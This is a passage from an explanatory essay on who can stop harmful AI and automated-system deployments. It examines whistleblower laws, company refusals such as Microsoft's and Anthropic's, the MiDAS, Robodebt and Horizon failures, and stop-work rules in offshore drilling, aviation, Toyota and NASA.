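Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had recently posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). One had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared the information with an AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The published accounts do not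 establish whether the information included a safety warning, so they do not show that OpenAI punished anyone for giving one. The dismissals could still make colleagues more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) described concerns from more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and others felt that executives didn't appreciate how serious the risks had become. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how widely staff share these views.

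An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and the company might slow down or hold a model back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Neither spokesperson identified an employee who could stop a release if the executives disagreed.

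Similar complaints go back at least to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

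### Should people write warnings down?

A written warning is harder to soften or forget, but a court can order a company to hand it over. *AI's existential legal crisis* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) argues that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation". Product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a danger, and punitive damages on whether it knew and went ahead anyway. Companies that discuss risks openly create evidence on both points, so VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour.

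VandeHei and Allen also give the opposite argument, that AI companies can use their records to show that they often spoke about the dangers and worked to protect users. Which argument is more convincing will depend largely on what the company did after the warning. Suppose the nurse emails the executive about the missed emergencies. The email is evidence of reasonable care if he then delays the launch and orders a larger pilot, but if he launches anyway and a patient dies, it shows that he knew about the problem.

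A written record of warnings is therefore a legal risk mainly for a company that ignores them. A cautious lawyer may still prefer a telephone call to a written warning, because nobody knows in advance whether the company's response will satisfy a jury. But hiding or destroying records is also a legal risk, given the EU's presumption of a defect and the obstruction charge against McKinsey.

American law already protects some safety records. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use safety improvements made after the injury to prove that a company was at fault, but the rule does not cover warnings written beforehand. A 2005 federal law on patient safety keeps much of what hospitals report to registered patient safety organisations out of court, so that staff can discuss mistakes candidly. The nurse's warning could qualify if the hospital reported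 it to one of these organisations, but an email between the integrator's engineers normally would not.

### Warnings that can't leave the company

Contracts often prevent one company from telling another about a fault. An integrator's tester might find that the model garbles drug names, but the contract with the model provider makes test results confidential. The integrator can report the fault to the provider but may not be free to tell its hospital customer. A consultant's contract may let the client decide who sees the consultant's findings. A client can also leave a critical report unfinished, as happened with a review of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

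Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A description of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, and suppliers want to keep their methods from competitors. But to hold back the assistant, the hospital only needs to know that the model makes dangerous mistakes with drug names, how often, and in which versions. The contracts could allow any company in the chain to share this with a named safety officer at the hospital.

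### What protects people who speak up?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the largest models from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is broadly the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The triage assistant falls outside that definition because it harms patients one at a time.

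SB 53 also requires the largest of these companies to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to their officers and directors. This gets some warnings past middle managers, but the law does not require directors to act on them.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is much broader, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. They can report a breach at their own organisation or at another they deal with through work. Organisations with at least 50 workers must generally have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employer that then punishes the person who reported must prove that it had another reason. This reverses the burden of proof that the *Challenger*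 engineers could not meet, but only for retaliation.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A hospital's decision to ignore its pilot result might count as such a failure.

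| Law | What the warning must concern | Who can receive it | Does it cover an integrator's or consultant's staff who warn about a client's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | Managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general and federal authorities | Not unless their employer develops the largest models, and then only about that employer |
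| EU Whistleblower Directive | An actual or likely breach of the EU laws it covers | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Yes, if the warning concerns such a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger | Managers, federal authorities and Congress | Probably, if they report to one of those recipients |

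Whether EU law protects someone who reports a problem depends on which rules already apply. Before December 2027, an integrator's engineer who reports the missed emergencies would not be reporting a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, though she might be reporting a breach of medical-device law. After that date, a hospital that keeps using the assistant despite its pilot result would probably be breaking its duty to suspend use. A consultant's employee who reported this to the authorities would then be protected, even though the act does not require the consultant to refuse.

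None of these laws clearly protects the most useful warning, one made directly to the client. The EU directive allows a hospital to open its reporting channel to its suppliers' staff but does not require it to. An American trade-secrets law lets employees, contractors and consultants disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but not to a customer, to report a suspected violation of law. The nurse is better protected, at least in California, where a separate law forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report patient safety problems.

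The hospital could close part of this gap when it buys the assistant. Its contracts could let staff of the integrator and the consultant report safety problems directly to the hospital's safety officer, and forbid their employers from punishing them for it. The employees may not be able to enforce a contract they did not sign, but the hospital could reserve the right to end the contract if their employer breaches it.

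## Who has actually stopped AI deployments, and who failed to?

Organisations sometimes stop AI systems, but they seldom announce it, so nobody knows how often it happens. The best count so far comes from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which searched a public database of AI incidents for abandoned systems and also surveyed people who build or oversee AI.

The AIAAIC database had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in its notes on how organisations had responded, and found 143 entries. They removed 52 entries that did not concern an AI system, or in which the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the database. Organisations had deployed 77 of these (85%) before abandoning them.

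Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of these decisions. Pressure from users, campaigners, journalists and others contributed to between 45 and 48, legal concerns to 37 or 38, technical problems to between 23 and 26, and a shortage of money or other resources to four. Some figures are ranges because the paper's text and table differ slightly, but the order is the same in both.

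The survey's 28 participants, by contrast, described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, only one of them at the deployment stage. Technical difficulties contributed to at least 11 of the 12, a lack of money, time or expertise to six, and ethical concerns to three. Most participants said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build a system.

Participants also described five systems that went ahead even though they thought their organisations should have stopped them. One was a tool for extracting details from leases. The participant had warned that the model might invent some details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

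Both samples are skewed. The database relies on public reports, and journalists are much more likely to hear about a system that has hurt people than one that a company quietly dropped during testing. Suppose organisations abandoned 100 systems before deployment and 20 afterwards, and the database recorded 2% of the early cases and 60% of the late ones. It would contain two early cases and 12 late ones, so 86% of abandonments would appear to happen after deployment, although the true share was 17%.

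The survey relied on volunteers from professional networks, who chose which projects to describe and may have favoured sensible technical decisions over products that harmed someone. Its 12 cases are also too few for reliable percentages. The 4% figure may understate the share of harmful systems that organisations stop, because the database may not record stops that came later or that nobody reported.

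Some stops are partial. Chappidi and Singh note that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, and that HireVue removed facial analysis from its hiring software but kept the rest.

### Three companies stop selling face recognition to police

Within four days in June 2020, three large suppliers of face recognition refused to supply it to American police forces. IBM said on 8 June that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition to anyone. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition product for a year. Microsoft then said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

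Researchers had warned these companies long before. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The worst product was wrong for about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A study the next year found a similar gap in Amazon's software, though Amazon disputed the study's method. The companies improved their products but kept selling them. They changed their policy only after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests against police racism spread across the country.

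IBM and Microsoft gave up little revenue by refusing to sell face recognition to police, because IBM's business in it was small and Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police departments anyway. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the refusals did not meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper be able to prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers.

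Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which covered only general-purpose products.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that an outside law firm would review the allegations and said its standard terms prohibited such use. Employees and activists had also spoken out, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

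On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report.

Microsoft could have cut off the unit at any time but did not know enough to do so. An earlier review, described in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from reading customers' files, so the later review relied on the company's own invoices, emails and other business records. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. But the business records showed how much storage the unit was using and where, so Microsoft might have asked questions sooner.

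Microsoft's refusal was narrow and probably late. Reporting by *The Guardian*, republished by the human rights organisation BHRRC, suggests that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft lost only part of one customer's business, because it continued to supply other products to the Israeli defence ministry, as Amnesty International pointed out.

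### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was much more expensive. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

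The company's reasons were partly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had no technical means to enforce its terms or shut down a model it had delivered.

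Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers, and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. In March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage or use for spying.

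More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Its actual losses may have been much smaller, because it made the forecast for a lawsuit and a judge suspended the measures on 26 March.

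Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning: the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and because Anthropic decides how to train them, it could limit what they do for the military. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

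The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate sabotage, not to punish a supplier for openly enforcing restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

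The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. This was later than planned because so many of its systems contained the model, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Pentagon also expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The technology chief of Palantir, a contractor that had built Claude into its military software, said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Anthropic therefore kept its own model out of the two uses but may not have prevented either.

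A serious argument against giving a supplier this kind of control is that Anthropic was refusing uses that might have been lawful, whereas Kraakman's gatekeepers help enforce the law against their clients. Voters also cannot remove Anthropic's executives. The argument is weaker when a supplier refuses because its model may be unreliable, since the company that trained a model has better evidence than most customers about when it fails. But if the September ruling stands, an American company that limits military use of its product for safety reasons could lose far more than the contract.

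All three provider refusals concerned a type of customer or use. None involved a provider cutting off an integrator after seeing poor results from a particular system, such as the triage assistant.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The best-documented cases of integrators, consultants and buyers failing to stop a system are MiDAS in Michigan, Robodebt in Australia and Horizon in the United Kingdom. These older systems did not use modern AI. MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied fixed rules to income records, and Horizon was accounting software. They are still useful comparisons because courts and public inquiries established who knew about the faults and what those people did.

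Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013 to process benefit claims and detect fraud. Three contractors had worked on the project, which cost about $47 million. If an employer's figures did not match a claimant's, the software could spread the person's earnings evenly over several months and treat them as having worked while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within 10 days, the software could issue a fraud finding without a staff member reviewing the case. The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

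The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Of the findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement improved accuracy, but the process still wrongly accused people too often to be safe.

Claimants and their lawyers raised the alarm, and in April 2015 some of them sued in federal court. The agency could turn off the automatic findings without anyone's permission, and did so a few months later. It had little financial reason to act sooner, since its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

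The people the agency accused paid for the errors at first, and some went bankrupt. The state later refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after Michigan's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, the state agreed to a settlement of another $20 million, none of it from the contractors. That would be about $500 for each of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, but only some of them qualified.

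### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also assumed that people earned their income evenly. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The scheme would divide the A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those on benefits, when the person had earned nothing. It would then demand some of the benefits back unless the person could prove they hadn't earned that income.

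The government had warnings from the beginning:

- In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention the problem.
- In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, Terry Carney, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have put the question before a court, and continued the scheme.
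- In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice that the use of averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

In 2017 the Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, hired the consultancy PwC for nearly A$1 million to review the scheme and recommend improvements. PwC gave presentations and wrote most of a report, but never finalised it. The firm had no power to stop the scheme, and a finished report might have changed nothing. But PwC could have insisted on delivering one, which would have made it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had told them about the problems it described.

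The ministers and senior officials responsible could have stopped the scheme at any point. The government had already budgeted for the expected savings, so stopping would have left a gap. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, two months after its most senior legal adviser had concluded that the practice was unlawful. Eight days later it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato over her own debt.

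By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In a settlement that a court approved in 2021, it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers funded all of this. A royal commission (a powerful public inquiry), which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

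### The Post Office's Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, built by Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often assumed theft. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

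One buyer did refuse. The government had commissioned the system for both the Post Office and the agency that paid welfare benefits, but cancelled the benefits part in May 1999 after long delays. The Post Office formally accepted Horizon that September, although testing had shown discrepancies in its accounts that ICL was still working to fix.

Fujitsu knew more than anyone else about Horizon's faults. Its engineers kept records of bugs that could create false shortfalls. Some engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Fujitsu also supplied witnesses who defended the system in court. It could have refused, but it was protecting a valuable contract with the Post Office.

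In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate subpostmasters' complaints. The firm reported defects in the system in July 2013. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but it ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and did not show Clarke's advice to people it had already convicted until 2020.

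The Post Office could not realistically have switched off Horizon once it was in use, because more than 11,000 branches would have had no way to keep accounts. But it could have refused to treat Horizon's figures as proof of theft. A buyer of an AI system may have the same choice. If the hospital network could not run its emergency departments without the triage assistant, it could still require a nurse's agreement before the assistant sent anyone to wait.

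In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled with 555 subpostmasters for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving about £20,000 each. After a television drama about the scandal aired in January 2024, the government quickly introduced a law to overturn the convictions. By late 2025 the government had paid more than £1.2 billion in compensation, while Fujitsu, which had accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, had not yet paid anything.

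### What made organisations stop?

| What stopped | Early warning | Stop | Delay | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of face recognition to US police | Published research, February 2018 | June 2020 | 28 months | Nationwide protests |
| Cloud services for Unit 8200 | Newspaper report, August 2025 | September 2025 | 50 days | The same report, and pressure from staff |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Later in 2015 | A few months, after 18 months of use | The same lawsuit |
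| Robodebt's use of averages alone | Internal legal advice, late 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | A court case the government expected to lose |
| Most prosecutions based on Horizon | Faults in testing, 1999 | From 2013 | 14 years | An outside investigation and a barrister's advice |

Private warnings took the longest to have any effect. Robodebt's lawyers and Horizon's testers reported problems to organisations that could conceal them. Microsoft, by contrast, acted within weeks of a newspaper report. Five cases can't establish a rule, and publicity didn't always work quickly. *Computer Weekly* reported subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon as early as 2009. Lawsuits were harder to ignore because the organisation had to defend its system in court.

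Poor performance can stop a system sooner if the organisation using it pays for the errors. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed a business that used an algorithm to help price and buy homes. It had overpaid for many of them and expected to lose more than $500 million. Because Zillow owned the homes, its mistakes appeared in its own accounts within months. By contrast, Robodebt's errors first appeared in the government's accounts as money that people owed it, and MiDAS's errors brought in penalties.

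Cost also stopped one of the best-known attempts to use AI in a hospital. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a system, built on IBM's Watson, to recommend cancer treatments. About $39 million went to IBM and $21 million to PwC, which had worked on the business plan. The hospital put the project on hold in 2016 without having used the system to treat patients. When IBM ended its support that September, it told the hospital that the system was not ready for clinical use and that nobody should use it on patients. IBM was the integrator, and it refused only after it had received its fees.

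Organisations may also cite cost when they have other reasons for withdrawing a system. Chappidi and Singh report that Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation. In public, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Someone inside a company who wants to stop a harmful system may therefore do better to show managers what keeping it will cost than to call it unethical.

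No consultant stopped any of the systems described here. Second Sight came closest. Its findings helped end most Horizon prosecutions, and its client then dismissed the firm. Consultants may refuse more often than these cases suggest, because a firm that turns down a job or advises a client not to buy seldom leaves a public record.

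## What makes a stop rule work in other industries?

Government lawyers warned about Robodebt, and Fujitsu's engineers knew about Horizon's bugs, but neither group could stop the system. Some industries give people close to the danger the power to stop work. Anyone on an American offshore oil rig can stop a dangerous job. An airline captain or dispatcher can stop a flight from leaving, a Toyota worker can halt a production line, and one engineer can hold up a rocket launch.

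Federal regulations govern the rigs and the airlines. The Toyota and launch arrangements are mostly company and agency practice.

| Setting | Who may stop | On what ground | Who may restart | What protects the person who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rig | Anyone working there | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The person with "ultimate work authority", who must record the decision in writing | The company's procedures must rule out reprisals |
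| US domestic airline flight | The captain or the dispatcher | Either one's opinion that the flight is unsafe as planned | Both must agree to release the flight | Nothing in the rule itself; a separate law protects people who report safety violations |
| Toyota assembly line | Any worker on the line | Any problem, including falling behind | The team leader | Company custom |
| NASA launch | Any engineer asked for a "go" | A breach of a written limit, or an unresolved problem | The launch director, after a repair or an approved exception | A formal procedure for dissent |

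### Offshore rigs

In April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a rule from the federal offshore safety regulator, BSEE, later required companies to adopt "stop work authority" and "ultimate work authority".

The current eCFR text requires a company to give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent danger. They may also decline a task. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops safely. Any argument about whether the worker was right therefore takes place after the work has stopped, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to win the argument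 to get the launch postponed.

Only the person with ultimate work authority can decide that the danger is over. The company must make sure everyone knows who this is, including when the job passes to someone else. If several rigs or vessels work together, one person must hold the authority for the whole operation. The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster had shown the danger of unclear authority. The Coast Guard's investigators found that command had not clearly passed from the rig's installation manager to its captain after the explosions began, and that the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect from the well.

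The person who restarts the work usually has a schedule to meet, and the rule does not require the worker who stopped it to agree. But the written record at least shows who decided to restart it. The rule covers only imminent dangers, so slower ones go through a separate procedure for reporting unsafe conditions. A nurse with similar authority could stop the triage assistant from sending a man with chest pain to the waiting room, but it is less clear that she could switch it off because last month's figures showed a 20% miss rate.

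### Captains and dispatchers

An airline dispatcher works on the ground, planning each flight's route and fuel and following its progress. Under FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. FAA (2010) confirmed this joint responsibility in a legal interpretation. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them believes it cannot operate safely as planned. Under a related rule, they may sign the release only if both believe the flight is safe.

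The airline rule requires less proof than the offshore one, because an honest opinion is enough. It also combines the dispatcher's view of the weather along the whole route with the captain's knowledge of the aircraft and crew. The captain has a strong incentive to be careful because he or she will be on board. The people who approve the triage assistant don't have that incentive, because they aren't the patients waiting for care.

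Sharing the decision to stop works before take-off, when a delay is usually safe. In the air, someone may have to decide in seconds, so *Responsibility for operational control* gives the captain full authority over the rest of the crew.

Airlines can still put pressure on a captain. In January 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 had a jammed control surface on the tail and wanted to land at Los Angeles instead of continuing to San Francisco. The dispatcher left the choice to the captain but pointed out that landing there would cause a long delay. The captain chose Los Angeles anyway, but the aircraft crashed into the Pacific before reaching it, killing all 88 people on board. Worn-out machinery caused the crash, but the National Transportation Safety Board still recommended that regulators tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule, according to an FAA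 circular.

### The cord and the launch poll

At Toyota, a worker who finds a loose part or can't finish a task in time pulls a cord above the assembly line or, at some plants now, presses a button. A light and a tune summon the team leader. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, which usually takes less than a minute, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise it stops until the leader restarts it. Pulling the cord is a request for help as much as a veto, so a worker who is unsure loses little by pulling it.

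NASA's launch poll is a more formal stop rule. Shortly before lift-off, the launch director asks the engineers responsible for each system whether they are "go" or "no-go", and by convention a single "no-go" holds the countdown. The engineers compare their readings with limits NASA set well in advance. On 3 September 2022, hydrogen leaked as crews fuelled the Artemis I Moon rocket, and its concentration exceeded the permitted 4%. The engineers recommended "no-go", and the launch director called off the attempt. The rocket flew successfully about ten weeks later.

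Giving more people a veto catches more faults but causes more needless stops. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Two people would catch 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 51% of faults and needlessly stop 2% of sound launches. Twenty people would catch 99.9% of faults but needlessly stop 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 18% of sound launches. Toyota can tolerate that many false alarms because each delays work by only a minute or so. The calculation assumes that people judge independently, but twenty engineers who rely on the same faulty sensor may all say "go".

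Exceptions can defeat even a good stop rule. In 1985, after finding O-ring damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches that barred flights until someone had resolved the problem or justified an exception. The Presidential Commission found that the manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. The most senior launch managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA has since introduced a procedure that lets engineers take a disagreement up to the head of the agency, and it funds its safety and engineering authorities separately from its projects.

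### Do people use the power?

Workers at different companies can have the same power to stop production and use it very differently. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord that stops the assembly line about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that mistrust was the reason, but having a cord clearly wasn't enough to get the Ford workers to use it often.

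The crew of *Deepwater Horizon* had the power to stop work under their employer's policy. On the day of the explosion, they misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, and nobody stopped the job. The main failure was that they didn't understand the danger, which a right to stop work can't fix. But fear may also have kept people quiet. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. The well was also about six weeks behind schedule.

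People who run such schemes report similar reluctance. JPT's *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column in a petroleum engineers' magazine, says many front-line workers won't stop a job however often managers tell them they can. A practitioner quoted by SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, says workers may hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it". These are opinions from people who promote the schemes, but two small studies also found that telling workers they may stop is not enough. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and concluded that whether workers stop depends on the circumstances of the work as well as on their willingness. *Why Formal Stop Work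 Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) drew on interviews with six people from safety-critical industries in western Canada and found that the schemes differed in practice from what the companies advocated.

The most detailed evidence comes from a water utility where workers often stopped jobs. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on the three months a researcher spent there, riding along with six repair crews. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew.

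Operators rarely described handing over a job as a safety decision. A crew would hand over a job because another had a better tool or more people, or because the repair would outlast the shift. The dispatch office expected this and didn't ask for a justification. New operators discussed which jobs to hand over as part of learning the work. One operator said that when people stopped because they felt unsafe, others took them seriously.

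The company's safety checklists had much less effect. A crew that couldn't tick every item was supposed to cancel the job or get special permission. Yet all but one of the crews said at least one checklist they had used that day contained an impossible requirement, and they carried on. They reasoned that the next crew would have the same tools and face the same problem, so stopping would make nobody safer. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. The job was beside a railway line and needed a rail observer, whom the company could arrange.

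Crews were also more likely to continue if they had already dug a hole, customers had no water, or no other crew was free.

Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish as originally assigned, so many of their "stops" had little to do with danger. They also studied only one company and ten operators. But the other evidence fits well with their explanation that people stop readily when somebody else can do the job better later, and reluctantly when stopping only means the job doesn't get done. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies give workers other ways to complete a job, which the workers can arrange themselves, instead of relying on assertiveness training and written permission to stop. They also note that stop-work policies can make it easier to blame workers after an accident, because many policies oblige workers to stop unsafe work and some require them to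 sign a pledge to do so.

None of these studies measured whether stop-work authority reduces accidents.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence concerns auditors who could not stop anything themselves but whose reports could lead a regulator to act. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's high-pollution factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

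The factories chose these auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, leaving 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

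- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

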